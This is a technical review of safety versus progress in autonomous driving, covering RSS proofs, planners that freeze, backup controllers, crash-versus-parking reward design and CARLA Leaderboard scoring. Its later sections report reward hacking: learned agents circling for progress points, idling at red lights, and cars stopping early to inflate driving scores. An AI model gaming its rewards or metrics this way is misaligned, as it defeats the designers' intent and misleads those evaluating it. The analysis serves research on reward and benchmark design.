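A formal proof can confirm that the safe gap is no longer than necessary. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) analysed RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model has two cars in one lane, driving either in the same direction or towards each other. At a safe distance, each car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Below that distance, the cars must respond as RSS requires.

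They proved that cars which start at a safe distance and follow these rules never collide. The proof covers every controller that follows the rules, so a developer can choose any driving style within them without having to prove safety again.

They also proved what they call optimality, which means that if the initial gap is even slightly shorter than the safe distance, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. In the example above, a gap of 56.4 metres is too short, because in the worst case the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop and has only 56.4 + 25 = 81.4. Strauss and Mitsch class optimality as a liveness property because it states that something can happen, although the event here is a collision rather than an arrival.

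"Optimal" in this sense describes only the distance. A car that always stays 200 metres behind the one in front follows the rules, and so does a car that never sets off. In the paper's simulation of two cars approaching each other, allowing 6 seconds for the response instead of 1 made the cars stop much further apart. Both settings are safe, and the proofs give no reason to prefer the shorter response time. The proofs also leave out sideways movement, so they do not apply to lane changes.

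### The freezing robot problem

RSS makes fixed assumptions about other road users. A planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, may instead predict where everyone will be over the next few seconds and search for a path that stays clear of them. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how this approach can fail for robots in crowds, and called the failure the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the definition from that work, which is that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

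One reason is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to pass between two pedestrians standing 5 metres apart, and the planner allows for each of them to walk in any direction at 0.5 m/s. The space certain to be free between them shrinks by 1 metre each second, so it is 2 metres wide after three seconds, just enough for the car, and 1 metre wide after four. If the car needs four seconds to reach the pedestrians, the planner finds no safe path. If the car waits, they are still four seconds away, so the next calculation gives the same answer, even if neither of them moves.

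A planner can avoid freezing by accepting more risk at later points in its plan, since it will have better information by the time the car reaches them. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, describes a 2017 planner that does this. The planner still avoids imminent collisions, but uncertainty about later points no longer rules out every longer path.

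Better predictions solve only part of the problem, because people also make room for each other. Sun and colleagues give the example of a robot and a pedestrian approaching a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both. If the planner first predicts the pedestrian's path as though the robot were not there, that path goes straight through the doorway and leaves no space for the robot. The robot then gets out of the way, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little.

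Planning both paths together is not always enough either. In the same example, a planner that assumed the pedestrian's willingness to give way would stay constant made the robot rush through the door instead. Sun and colleagues argue that a planner has to model how this willingness changes as the robot and pedestrian get closer. They illustrate this with a single simulated encounter, which does not show how often such a model would help.

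They also argue that excessive caution starts well before a robot stops completely. They cite one set of experiments in which a robot's performance became three times worse at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55. A tester who counted only full stops would have missed most of the decline. A car shows the same excessive caution when it creeps across an intersection and slows the traffic behind it.

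### A planner that always arrives, but late

Even one other car can make a planner freeze. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) tested this in the CARLA simulator with a left turn across the path of an oncoming car that might or might not give way. A planner that must commit to one fixed path needs a path that is safe whatever the other driver does, so its best choice is to wait outside the intersection until the oncoming car has passed.

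A human driver would usually edge into the intersection, see whether the other car slows down, and then turn or wait. Rhinehart and colleagues built a planner that works this way. Its plan is contingent, meaning it specifies different actions for different reactions by the other driver. The planner also accounts for how moving forward can influence what the other driver does.

They compared it with several alternatives, including two that plan a single fixed path. The "underconfident" planner does not account for how the other driver might react to the car. The "overconfident" planner assumes that the other driver will cooperate. They ran each planner 30 times in each of three situations: the left turn, overtaking on a highway, and a right turn at a stop sign. The table shows each planner's totals over all 90 runs.

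| Planner | Reached the goal | Reached it as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 90 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 82 | 30 |
| Contingent | 83 | 82 |

The underconfident planner would have come first if the car only had to reach the goal eventually, but it comes last when the car must also match an expert's speed and safety. The last column combines speed and near-collisions, so the count alone doesn't show which one a planner failed on. Rhinehart and colleagues explain that the underconfident planner was slow because it always waited, while the overconfident one had near-collisions whenever the other vehicle did not give way.

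The researchers gave the underconfident planner the possible paths from the policy that had generated the training data, so that it would perform as well as a planner of its type could. Poor predictions therefore do not explain why it froze. Waiting outside the intersection made the planner too slow even when the oncoming car did not give way. The overconfident planner succeeded in 9 of the 30 left turns, which suggests that the oncoming car gave way in about that many, but the underconfident planner was too slow in all 30. This is probably because an expert who has to wait does so inside the intersection and can complete the turn sooner.

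Each run had only one other vehicle to negotiate with, so the wait always ended. In a steady stream of oncoming traffic, the same planner might not turn until the stream stopped.

### When a backup controller takes over

A car can also stop because a second system overrides the planner. The Simplex architecture provides a safety guarantee for software that is too complex to verify. Its main controller is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A much simpler backup controller is designed only for safety, and a switch hands it control when the situation becomes dangerous. When RSS is used in this design, Hasuo explains, the switch monitors the safe distance and the backup controller brakes. The main controller takes over again if the gap becomes safe, but otherwise the car may stay where it is.

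*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this drawback. In an older design, Perception Simplex, the backup looks for obstacles with a laser sensor and can only bring the car to a full stop. It has no lane information, so it may brake for an object outside the car's path. The new design gives the backup the lane positions that the main software has detected. The backup then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

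The researchers tested both designs in CARLA on a road with a stationary obstacle and no traffic. To simulate a main controller that fails to detect the obstacle, they recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times. They measured collisions per run, completion time, and route completion rate, which in this study is the share of runs that reached the end of the route.

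| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in lane: runs finished | Obstacle beside lane: runs finished | Obstacle beside lane: completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 1 | 0% | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Older backup | 0 | 0% | 10% | 15.3 s |
| New backup | 0 | 0% | 70% | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the lane, both backups prevented every collision, but no car finished the route. A car that never moved would have had the same results. When the obstacle was beside the lane, no design had a collision, so the collision rate could not distinguish any of them from a motionless car. Only the completion rate shows that the older backup stopped the car unnecessarily in nine runs out of ten.

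The completion times don't show this difference because they include only finished runs, as in SafeBench. The older backup's 15.3 seconds comes from a single run. If unfinished runs counted as 30 seconds, the averages would be 28.5 seconds for the older backup and 19.6 for the new one.

Completion rates were low partly because the test ended a run as soon as emergency braking had stopped the car. Stopping for an undetected obstacle in the lane is the right response, and a real car might then have driven around it. In a separate experiment in the nuPlan simulator, the backup sent the planner the obstacle's position so that it could choose a new path. The car finished 29 of 39 runs (74%), because it sometimes began to change lanes before emergency braking became necessary. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because the planner and simulator were different.

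The new backup is less cautious, and this has a price if the main software misses the obstacle and also gets the lanes wrong. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk from three probabilities: f₁, that the lane error leads to unsafe driving directly; f₂, that the missed obstacle does; and f₃, that the lane error misleads the backup. When both errors are present, the probability of failure is:

- f₁ with the older backup
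- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new backup
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no backup

If all three probabilities were 0.5, the results would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. Neither design guarantees safety when both errors occur. The guarantee covers only a missed obstacle with no other error, and it assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so these results provide little evidence about busy city streets.

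### Where the remedies stand

Shen and colleagues review several ways to keep robots that learn by trial and error from freezing. Some planners predict where a robot is likely to get stuck and adjust its speed to avoid those areas. In another system, robots share their expected arrival times at a hallway to avoid congestion. Other researchers train robots to weigh collision risk against progress, so that a risk no longer rules out an action completely. These methods reduce freezing but don't eliminate it, because they still need reliable predictions and a good balance between safety and progress.

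For rule-based systems, Hasuo suggests allowing more kinds of safe response. If a car may swerve as well as brake, it can drive safely in more situations, so the rules need to restrict it less often.

The latest planners can still lose progress as they become safer. In *ConsistencyPlanner*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a planner that uses a consistency model, a type of generative model that can turn random noise into a driving action in a single step. This takes 15 milliseconds, compared with 122 for a similar planner that refines its answer over ten steps. They tested it in Waymax, a simulator that recreates eight-second scenes from recorded traffic. Their progress ratio is the distance the car travels along the route divided by the distance the recorded driver travelled, capped at 100%.

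| Planner | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyPlanner | 2.77% | 2.09% | 93.7% |
| PlanT | 3.08% | 2.29% | 95.4% |
| LatentDriver | 3.17% | 2.33% | 99.6% |

Among these three, the planner with the fewest collisions made the least progress. A fourth planner, EasyChauffeur-PPO, does not fit this pattern, since it had more collisions (4.72%) and made slightly less progress (98.3%) than LatentDriver. A car that stayed at its starting point would have an off-road rate of zero, and it would probably have few collisions because the simulated vehicles brake for traffic ahead of them. Its low progress ratio would show that it had not moved.

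The gap in progress between ConsistencyPlanner and LatentDriver is about six percentage points, equivalent to about half a second of driving at a steady speed in an eight-second scene. An average progress ratio of 93.7% could mean that the car fell slightly short in every scene, or that it went nowhere in about one scene in 16 and drove normally in the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from cautious behaviour at intersections, which suggests that it was uneven across scenes. They plan to include progress in the calculation that selects each action.

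## Reward functions for learned driving: parked, crashed and completed trips

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most points over time. The designer writes a reward function that sets how points are earned or lost, for example one point for every metre driven and minus ten for a crash.

Safety-only criteria are an even bigger problem in training than in testing, because they teach the car to stay parked instead of just passing one that does. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes an earlier system whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Never moving maximises that reward if the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. The system learned to drive only because its developers also trained it to imitate human drivers, and because some simulated vehicles replayed recorded movements and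 would run into a stationary car.

Designers therefore add points for driving. They must then decide how many points to deduct for a crash relative to the points for driving, and a penalty that is too large or too small produces bad behaviour.

### When a crash earns more than staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 early papers, from 2017 to 2020, and examines ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, it works out the total reward for three trips: the car drives well but crashes halfway, stays parked, or reaches its destination. The tenth was left out because a collision appeared to be impossible in that paper's task.

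Seven of the nine reward functions scored a trip that was certain to end in a crash higher than leaving the car parked, though most people would prefer to leave it parked.

| Task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction with hidden traffic, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| City routes in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
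| City routes with turn commands, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City routes with planned manoeuvres, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City routes with a target speed, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

(The appendix prints −516 for the crash in the first row, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The paper's later calculations include it.)

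In most of the seven reward functions, the car earns points continuously while it drives, and the penalty for a crash is small by comparison. The 2017 CARLA reward gives one point per metre. It deducts 0.00002 points for the damage in a crash that wrecks the car and 2 for leaving the lane, so two metres of driving make up for the crash. In the last row, the car earns up to one point every tenth of a second for driving at the right speed and loses one point for a crash.

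These totals are estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed faultless driving up to the crash and, where a paper gave no route length, assumed one, usually 1 km. They also ignored discounting, a common technique that makes later points count for less. Including it would probably not improve the results for the seven, because at a typical discount of 1% per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its value.

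The penalties may be low partly because of how researchers chose them. For eight of the ten papers, researchers explained their process to Knox and colleagues, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A low crash penalty makes that easier.

### How often a car may crash before parking is better

All nine reward functions give the most points for a completed trip, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash. But real drivers sometimes fail, so it is more useful to know how much risk a reward function allows before staying parked becomes the better choice. Knox and colleagues measure this with the indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward.

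In their example, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and a completed trip 10. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two choices are equal when

−5 = 10p − 10(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.25. Driving is therefore the better choice as soon as more than one trip in four succeeds, even if all the others end in a crash.

To compare this with human driving, they convert it to kilometres per crash:

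kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. With p = 0.25 and a 1 km route, the car completes one trip for every three crashes, so it drives 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash.

Only the two reward functions that ranked parking above the crash have such an indifference point. Under the other seven, driving is better than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

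| Task | Success rate needed | Crashes allowed | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 96.2% | 1 in 26 trips | 1.02 |
| Junction with hidden traffic | 83.5% | 1 in 6 trips | 0.11 |

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. The result was roughly one crash every 2,000 km. All nine reward functions would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed this often. Even the strictest, for driving through a crowd, would favour driving if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often.

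One crash in every 26 trips would be unacceptable on any road. The comparison with human drivers is harsh in some respects, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 2,000. The racing game was never meant to meet road safety standards, the two tasks in the table above are difficult and only about 40 and 20 metres long, and the human figures leave out minor crashes that nobody reports to the police.

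### A penalty so high that the learner parks

The obvious correction is a much larger crash penalty. Suppose a designer keeps the values of −5 for parking and 10 for a completed trip, but wants driving to be worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once in 1,000 trips. A completed trip is worth 15 points more than staying parked. At the break-even point, one crash has to cancel the advantage of 999 completed trips, so its value must be

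−5 − 999 × 15 = −14,990

or about −15,000. On a 1 km route this still allows a crash every 1,000 km, twice as often as the estimate for the drunk teenagers. Matching them would take a value of about −30,000.

A learner that has improved a great deal may still crash once in ten trips. Its average reward for driving is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 14,990 = −1,490, while parking gives −5. If it halves its crash rate, driving still averages about −740. The learner earns the most reward by never moving, but then it doesn't get the practice that would make it safer.

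*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how simulated cars can learn to stay still early in training. At first, the cars act randomly, so they hit road edges and each other far more often than they reach their goals. Nearly everything the learner tries has a bad result, so it becomes less likely to choose actions such as accelerating, and the cars may eventually freeze on the road.

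Excessive caution can also make a car crawl. *ReBound* (2026) presents a method for learning to drive fast without a person resetting the vehicle after each collision. A version with only one of the method's two main components collided less often than one of the comparison methods, but it settled at 0.59 m/s, about 2 km/h, on a simulated track. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that when designers combine safety rewards with extra points for good habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane, the car may learn to follow other vehicles at low speed indefinitely.

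### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues anticipated this objection to their check. They suggested starting with a policy (the learner's rule for choosing actions) that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that is raised to its proper value as the learner improves.

This table gives the crash penalty at which driving and parking are equally good. Any larger penalty makes parking better. In this example, the penalty would have to follow the learner's progress closely.

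| Trips that end in a crash | Break-even crash value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −20 |
| 1 in 10 | −140 |
| 1 in 100 | −1,490 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −14,990 |

If a designer raises the penalty to 1,490 while the learner still crashes once in ten trips, parking becomes the better choice again. Early in training, when the learner may crash on every trip, driving is better than parking only if a crash is worth more than −5, the value of staying parked. Knox and colleagues criticise ranking a crash above staying parked in a finished reward function, but that ranking may be necessary at first unless the learner starts with some driving skill or earns points for part of a trip.

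Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026), in *MILER*, trained a car in a simulator to drive around obstacles on roads and rough ground. They started with low penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training so that the car would not learn to stand still. Two real vehicles then drove a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h.

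This is good evidence that a growing penalty can be part of a working system, but it doesn't show that the penalty was decisive, because training also ended a run if the car stopped before its goal, and most of the reward depended on progress. Ending those runs was reasonable because the simulated obstacles never moved, so the car never had to wait for one to pass. Driving 17.3 km without a collision is too short a test to show whether the car would meet a standard of one crash in 2,000 km.

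*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) increases the penalties for collisions and leaving the road during training, while reducing the reward for progress to zero. By the end, the cars have learned to drive towards a goal, and the reward for reaching it gives them a reason to keep moving.

Many learners include a critic, a component that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Changing the penalty makes the critic's earlier estimates wrong, and *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that this can lead the learner to a poor solution. The paper's method also stores the best collision-free runs for the learner to imitate, which resembles Knox and colleagues' suggestion of a better starting policy.

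A car trained with a low collision penalty can still learn to avoid most collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues gave 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A parked car gets 0, while a car that collides once and still reaches its goal gets 0.25. In 10,000 new traffic scenes, their trained cars reached the goal 99.8% of the time and collided only 0.44% of the time, because a trip without penalties still earned the most. The indifference point, which shows when a car should refuse to drive, therefore does not predict how well the car will drive. However, the scenes last at most nine seconds, so a 0.44% collision rate means roughly one collision per half hour of driving.

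### Charging the car for waiting

Designers can also make the car lose points while it stands still. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, deducts points at every step to keep the car from idling or spinning indefinitely without approaching the parking area. *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, penalizes idling and can end the run when the car is stuck.

If the penalty for waiting is too high, the car may crash rather than wait. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an obstacle that blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but a car in training may hit the obstacle because the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision.

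The roundabout reward that Knox and colleagues examined deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing. A crash also ends the run, which stops further deductions.

Abouelazm and colleagues do not penalise a car for running out of time, since it may have good reason to wait at a junction. They reward progress instead, and give it a high weight because a low one could lead the car to stay still permanently. They also deduct points when the car gets too close to other road users, using distances adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so the car loses points before a collision happens. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, this reward reduced collision rates by an average of 21% compared with other rewards, and the cars got further along their routes.

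### Collecting reward by driving in circles

A reward for movement discourages parking, but the car may then collect points without getting closer to its destination. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets points for reducing visible clutter, so it hides things under tables.

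Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that drives in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly. They found no such extreme case in the driving papers they reviewed, probably because designers working by trial and error would have noticed it and changed the reward.

Some of those rewards still let a car score more by driving around than by arriving. The 2018 reward for city routes with turn commands gives points for speed at every step and nothing extra for arriving. A car that drives 1 km to its destination at 60 km/h arrives after a minute with 36,000 points. If it drove around at the same speed until the six-minute time limit, it would collect 216,000, minus any penalties for steering against its commands.

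The same weakness appears in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends. To discourage freezing, the reward adds the robot's speed and turning rate at every step. If both are 1, the robot gets 2 points per step for driving in circles, so after 250 steps it has the same 500 points it would get for escaping. The reward for moving towards the exit cancels out over a full circle. The robot may not have room to circle in a narrow dead end, but the same reward would be risky in an open car park.

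*OVRL-V2* (2023) documents a real case of an agent exploiting its reward in indoor navigation. An earlier reward gave points for turning towards the goal and deducted points for turning away, but only within a certain distance of the goal. The trained agent repeatedly entered and left that area, because it could turn away outside without losing points, then come back in and collect the points again.

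The way to close this loophole is to reward the change in a quantity that depends only on where the car is. For driving, the natural choice is the remaining length of the route:

progress in one step = (remaining route before − remaining route after) / total route

(Knox and colleagues print the subtraction in the opposite order, which would make progress negative, but they say a successful trip adds up to 1.) A car that returns to its starting point gets 0, as it does with the progress rate that Ramdhan and colleagues use, but measuring along the route does not penalise a car for following a bend.

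The car must lose points when it moves backwards along the route. Suppose a lap takes the car 50 metres closer to the end of a 2 km route and then 50 metres back. The car earns 0.025 points on the way out and loses 0.025 on the way back. If the designer counts only gains, the car can earn as much from 40 laps as from completing the route.

A reward for progress along the route still gives every metre equal value. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and does not start the others. Both average 0.5 for progress, but most passengers would prefer a cancelled ride to being left halfway. An extra reward for arriving would give the second car a higher score, although the right amount depends on the passenger and the trip.

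### CaRL: multiplying progress by penalties

Jaeger and colleagues use progress along the route as the only source of points. At each step, the reward is

reward = route completed in this step × penalty factors − terminal penalty

The first term is a percentage, so completing a whole route is worth 100 points. The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the points for faults such as speeding. A serious infraction ends the run, so the car cannot earn the remaining points. The terminal penalty is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for anything else.

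A parked car therefore gets 0, a car that drives faultlessly and crashes halfway gets 49, and a car that completes the route without fault gets 100. CaRL fails Knox and colleagues' comparison in the same way as the seven older reward functions, because it scores the crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep the terminal penalty small on purpose, so that the learner does not lose points for starting to drive. On a 1 km training route, a beginner that drives faultlessly for just over ten metres and then crashes scores higher than a parked car.

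The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future points. A car that crashes halfway loses 51 points compared with finishing the route, but one that crashes after 95% of the route loses only 6. The reward therefore deters crashes less near the destination, where a crash is just as harmful.

The trained car crashed much less than Roach, a well-known older system that Jaeger and colleagues retrained for comparison. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was about one-seventh of Roach's, and collisions with pedestrians were rarer still. It also drove 31% faster on average than the best rule-based system in the test, so it did not avoid crashes by driving very slowly.

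Roach's reward adds separate points for the right speed, position and direction. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car earns all the speed points at no risk. Early in training, Roach sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Most versions eventually stopped doing this, but the final ones still slowed down when approaching green lights. CaRL's reward removes the incentive because a stationary car earns nothing and the total is limited to 100.

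Jaeger and colleagues also trained the same learner with each reward using mini-batches of different sizes. A mini-batch is the group of examples the learner uses for each adjustment, and larger ones make it practical to train on much more data. The results are driving scores out of 100, which combine route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
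|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the car trained on Roach's reward stayed still on many routes, where it could score well for position and direction. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. With the smaller mini-batch, however, Roach's reward worked better than CaRL's, because its frequent feedback makes learning easier.

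CaRL scored 64 after training on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with several other changes. Roach scored 22 with its original settings and much less data, so the reward explains only part of that gap. In the table's fairer comparison, the best result with CaRL's reward is only four points above the best with Roach's. The larger benefit of CaRL's reward is that training kept improving as the amount of data grew.

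CaRL had been tested only in simulation, with perfect information about the surrounding traffic. Steinecker and colleagues later applied a similar reward to real vehicles. They add the reward's terms instead of multiplying them, but while the car is driving, every positive term is proportional to progress, so standing still before reaching the goal earns nothing.

Adding terms that a stationary car can satisfy again rewards the car for not moving. For nuPlan, another driving simulator, Jaeger and colleagues tried a reward that sums route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in a ratio of 5:5:4:2. A stationary car that nothing approaches gets full marks on the last three, or 11 of every 16 points. Together with twice as much training, this reward raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points. In nuPlan, the car starts each run at the speed of a recorded human driver,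 so it cannot avoid driving, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. In early CARLA trials, the same reward made the results worse because the learner got stuck not driving.

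## The CARLA Leaderboard: slow driving and early stopping

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for self-driving software. Teams submit a driving system, and the organisers' server runs it in the CARLA simulator on secret routes. The score has always combined safety with progress, so a motionless car scores zero. Teams still found two ways to score well without driving well. They first made their cars drive very slowly, and later made them stop after a small part of the route. The organisers have revised the rules twice.

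The main measure, the driving score, is calculated for each route and then averaged:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion runs from 0 to 100. The infraction penalty starts at 1. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies it by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with another vehicle, 0.65 for each collision with a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

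A parked car scores 0, and circling doesn't help, because the run ends once the car is more than 30 metres from its route.

### Version 1.0: low speed costs nothing

Version 1.0 did not penalize slow driving, so a car could crawl along the whole route without losing points, as long as it finished before the simulation timed out.

Low speed makes nearly every hazard easier to handle. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s (29 km/h), but 50 metres from 20 m/s (72 km/h). *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes two rule-based planners with these top target speeds, the slower built for version 1.0 of the leaderboard and the faster for version 2.0.

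According to *SimLingo*, most models on version 1.0 drove very slowly for this reason. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) add in *PlanT 2.0* that pedestrians became irrelevant at such speeds, and that cars could ignore stop signs even though the criteria list a penalty for running one. The original PlanT, a planner that learned by imitating a rule-based expert, matched that expert's performance on version 1.0 while ignoring pedestrians, running stop signs and driving unnaturally slowly.

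These cars did reach their destinations, so route completion could not expose them. A completion time or a speed measure would have.

### Version 2.0: a penalty for holding up traffic

Version 2.0 added 38 more complex scenarios, many of which require high speeds or leaving the lane to get around an obstacle. It also added a speed requirement. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the software compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the software applies a penalty that depends on how much slower the car is. At worst, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.70.

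As with the speed requirement that Wu and colleagues use, a car doesn't lose points for being in a slow queue. But the penalty for driving slowly is limited. A car that crawls the whole way can get the worst factor four times, which leaves 0.70⁴ = 0.24 of its score. Three collisions with other vehicles leave slightly less, 0.60³ = 0.22. With these coefficients, a car still scores higher by crawling if that prevents three collisions on a route.

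Three collisions is not many for the systems that compete. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues measured about 1.6 collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++, one of the best openly available systems, in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). At that rate, it would have about 20 collisions on a 12 km route. This does not show whether crawling would prevent three of them in the newer scenarios, and a slow car may also run out of time.

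One comparison gives a rough idea of how much the speed penalty lowers scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that Hydra-NeXt, a driving system, scored 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under the rules of Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short CARLA routes that measures speed separately. Those rules also relax the time limit, so the speed penalty may account for only part of the roughly eight-point difference.

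The first scores on version 2.0 were very low. *SimLingo* reports that TransFuser, a leading system on version 1.0, fell from 66.32 to 0.58 when it ran on the new routes without retraining. Harder scenarios caused much of the drop, and the way the score combines infractions on long routes also contributed.

### Why stopping early raised the score

The official validation routes for version 2.0 average 12.4 km, with around 100 scenarios on each. Multiplying penalties over that many scenarios gives even a very good driver a low score. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that gets exact information from the simulator, had an average penalty factor of 0.99 on short routes with one scenario each. At that rate, its factor over 100 scenarios would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The best version of TransFuser++ averaged 0.87 per scenario, which would fall to 0.25 after ten scenarios and 0.06 after twenty.

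At some point, another kilometre therefore costs more than it earns. Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out where. They describe a car by its infraction coefficient, I, the factor by which its penalty shrinks with each kilometre. A car that hits one vehicle and runs one red light per kilometre, for example, has I = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. If the route is L kilometres long and the car drives a fraction x of it, the expected score is

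score = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The first part, 100x, grows steadily with distance, while I^(xL) shrinks exponentially. The slope of the curve is

100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I)

which is zero when

x = −1 / (L ln I)

For their own car on long routes, they estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.295 km. The natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844, so the best stopping point is x = 1 / (10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115. The car should stop after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 km, where its expected score is 4.2, compared with 0.02 if it drove to the destination.

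The best distance to drive, in kilometres, is xL = −1 / ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. A car with I = 0.43 should stop after 1.2 km whether the destination is 5 km or 50 km away. At the best distance, the penalty factor is 1/e, about 0.37, for any value of I. A car therefore gains from stopping early if it expects its penalty factor to be below 0.37 at the destination. Two collisions with other vehicles bring the factor just below that threshold (0.60² = 0.36).

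The rule also explains why early stopping mattered less on version 1.0, which used the same multiplication. TransFuser scored 66 there, so its average factor must have been at least 0.66. A short route with a single scenario also avoids the problem, because few cars collide twice in 150 metres.

The formula assumes that infractions are evenly spaced. If they happen at random, some runs have fewer than average, and the best stopping point is further along the route. For a car whose only infractions are 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre, which also gives I = 0.43, the best stopping point moves from 1.2 to about 1.5 km. Zimmerlin and colleagues chose 1.5 km, though their stated reason was that I and L were only estimates.

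### What early stopping did to real scores

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested TransFuser++ on the 20 validation routes with and without early stopping. With early stopping, the car set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. They repeated the comparison with a version that had no training data from the test town. All figures are averages over three evaluations. PDM-Lite ran only without early stopping.

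| Driver | Stops early | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TransFuser++ | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TransFuser++, new town | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TransFuser++, new town | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| PDM-Lite | no | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

Stopping early made the first car's score five times higher, although the car drove only a sixth as far and no better than before. PDM-Lite would have gained little by stopping early, because its factor was still above 0.37 near the end of the route.

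The formula correctly predicts a loss but overstates its size. For a car with I = 0.43 that drives 68.5% of a 12.4 km route, it predicts a score of about 0.05, but the measured score was 0.96. This is probably because the formula describes a typical route, whereas a few routes with unusually few infractions can raise an average considerably.

The organisers introduced the speed penalty to discourage slow driving, but it first applies when a car has completed a quarter of the route. A car that stops after 11.5% of the route therefore also avoids this penalty.

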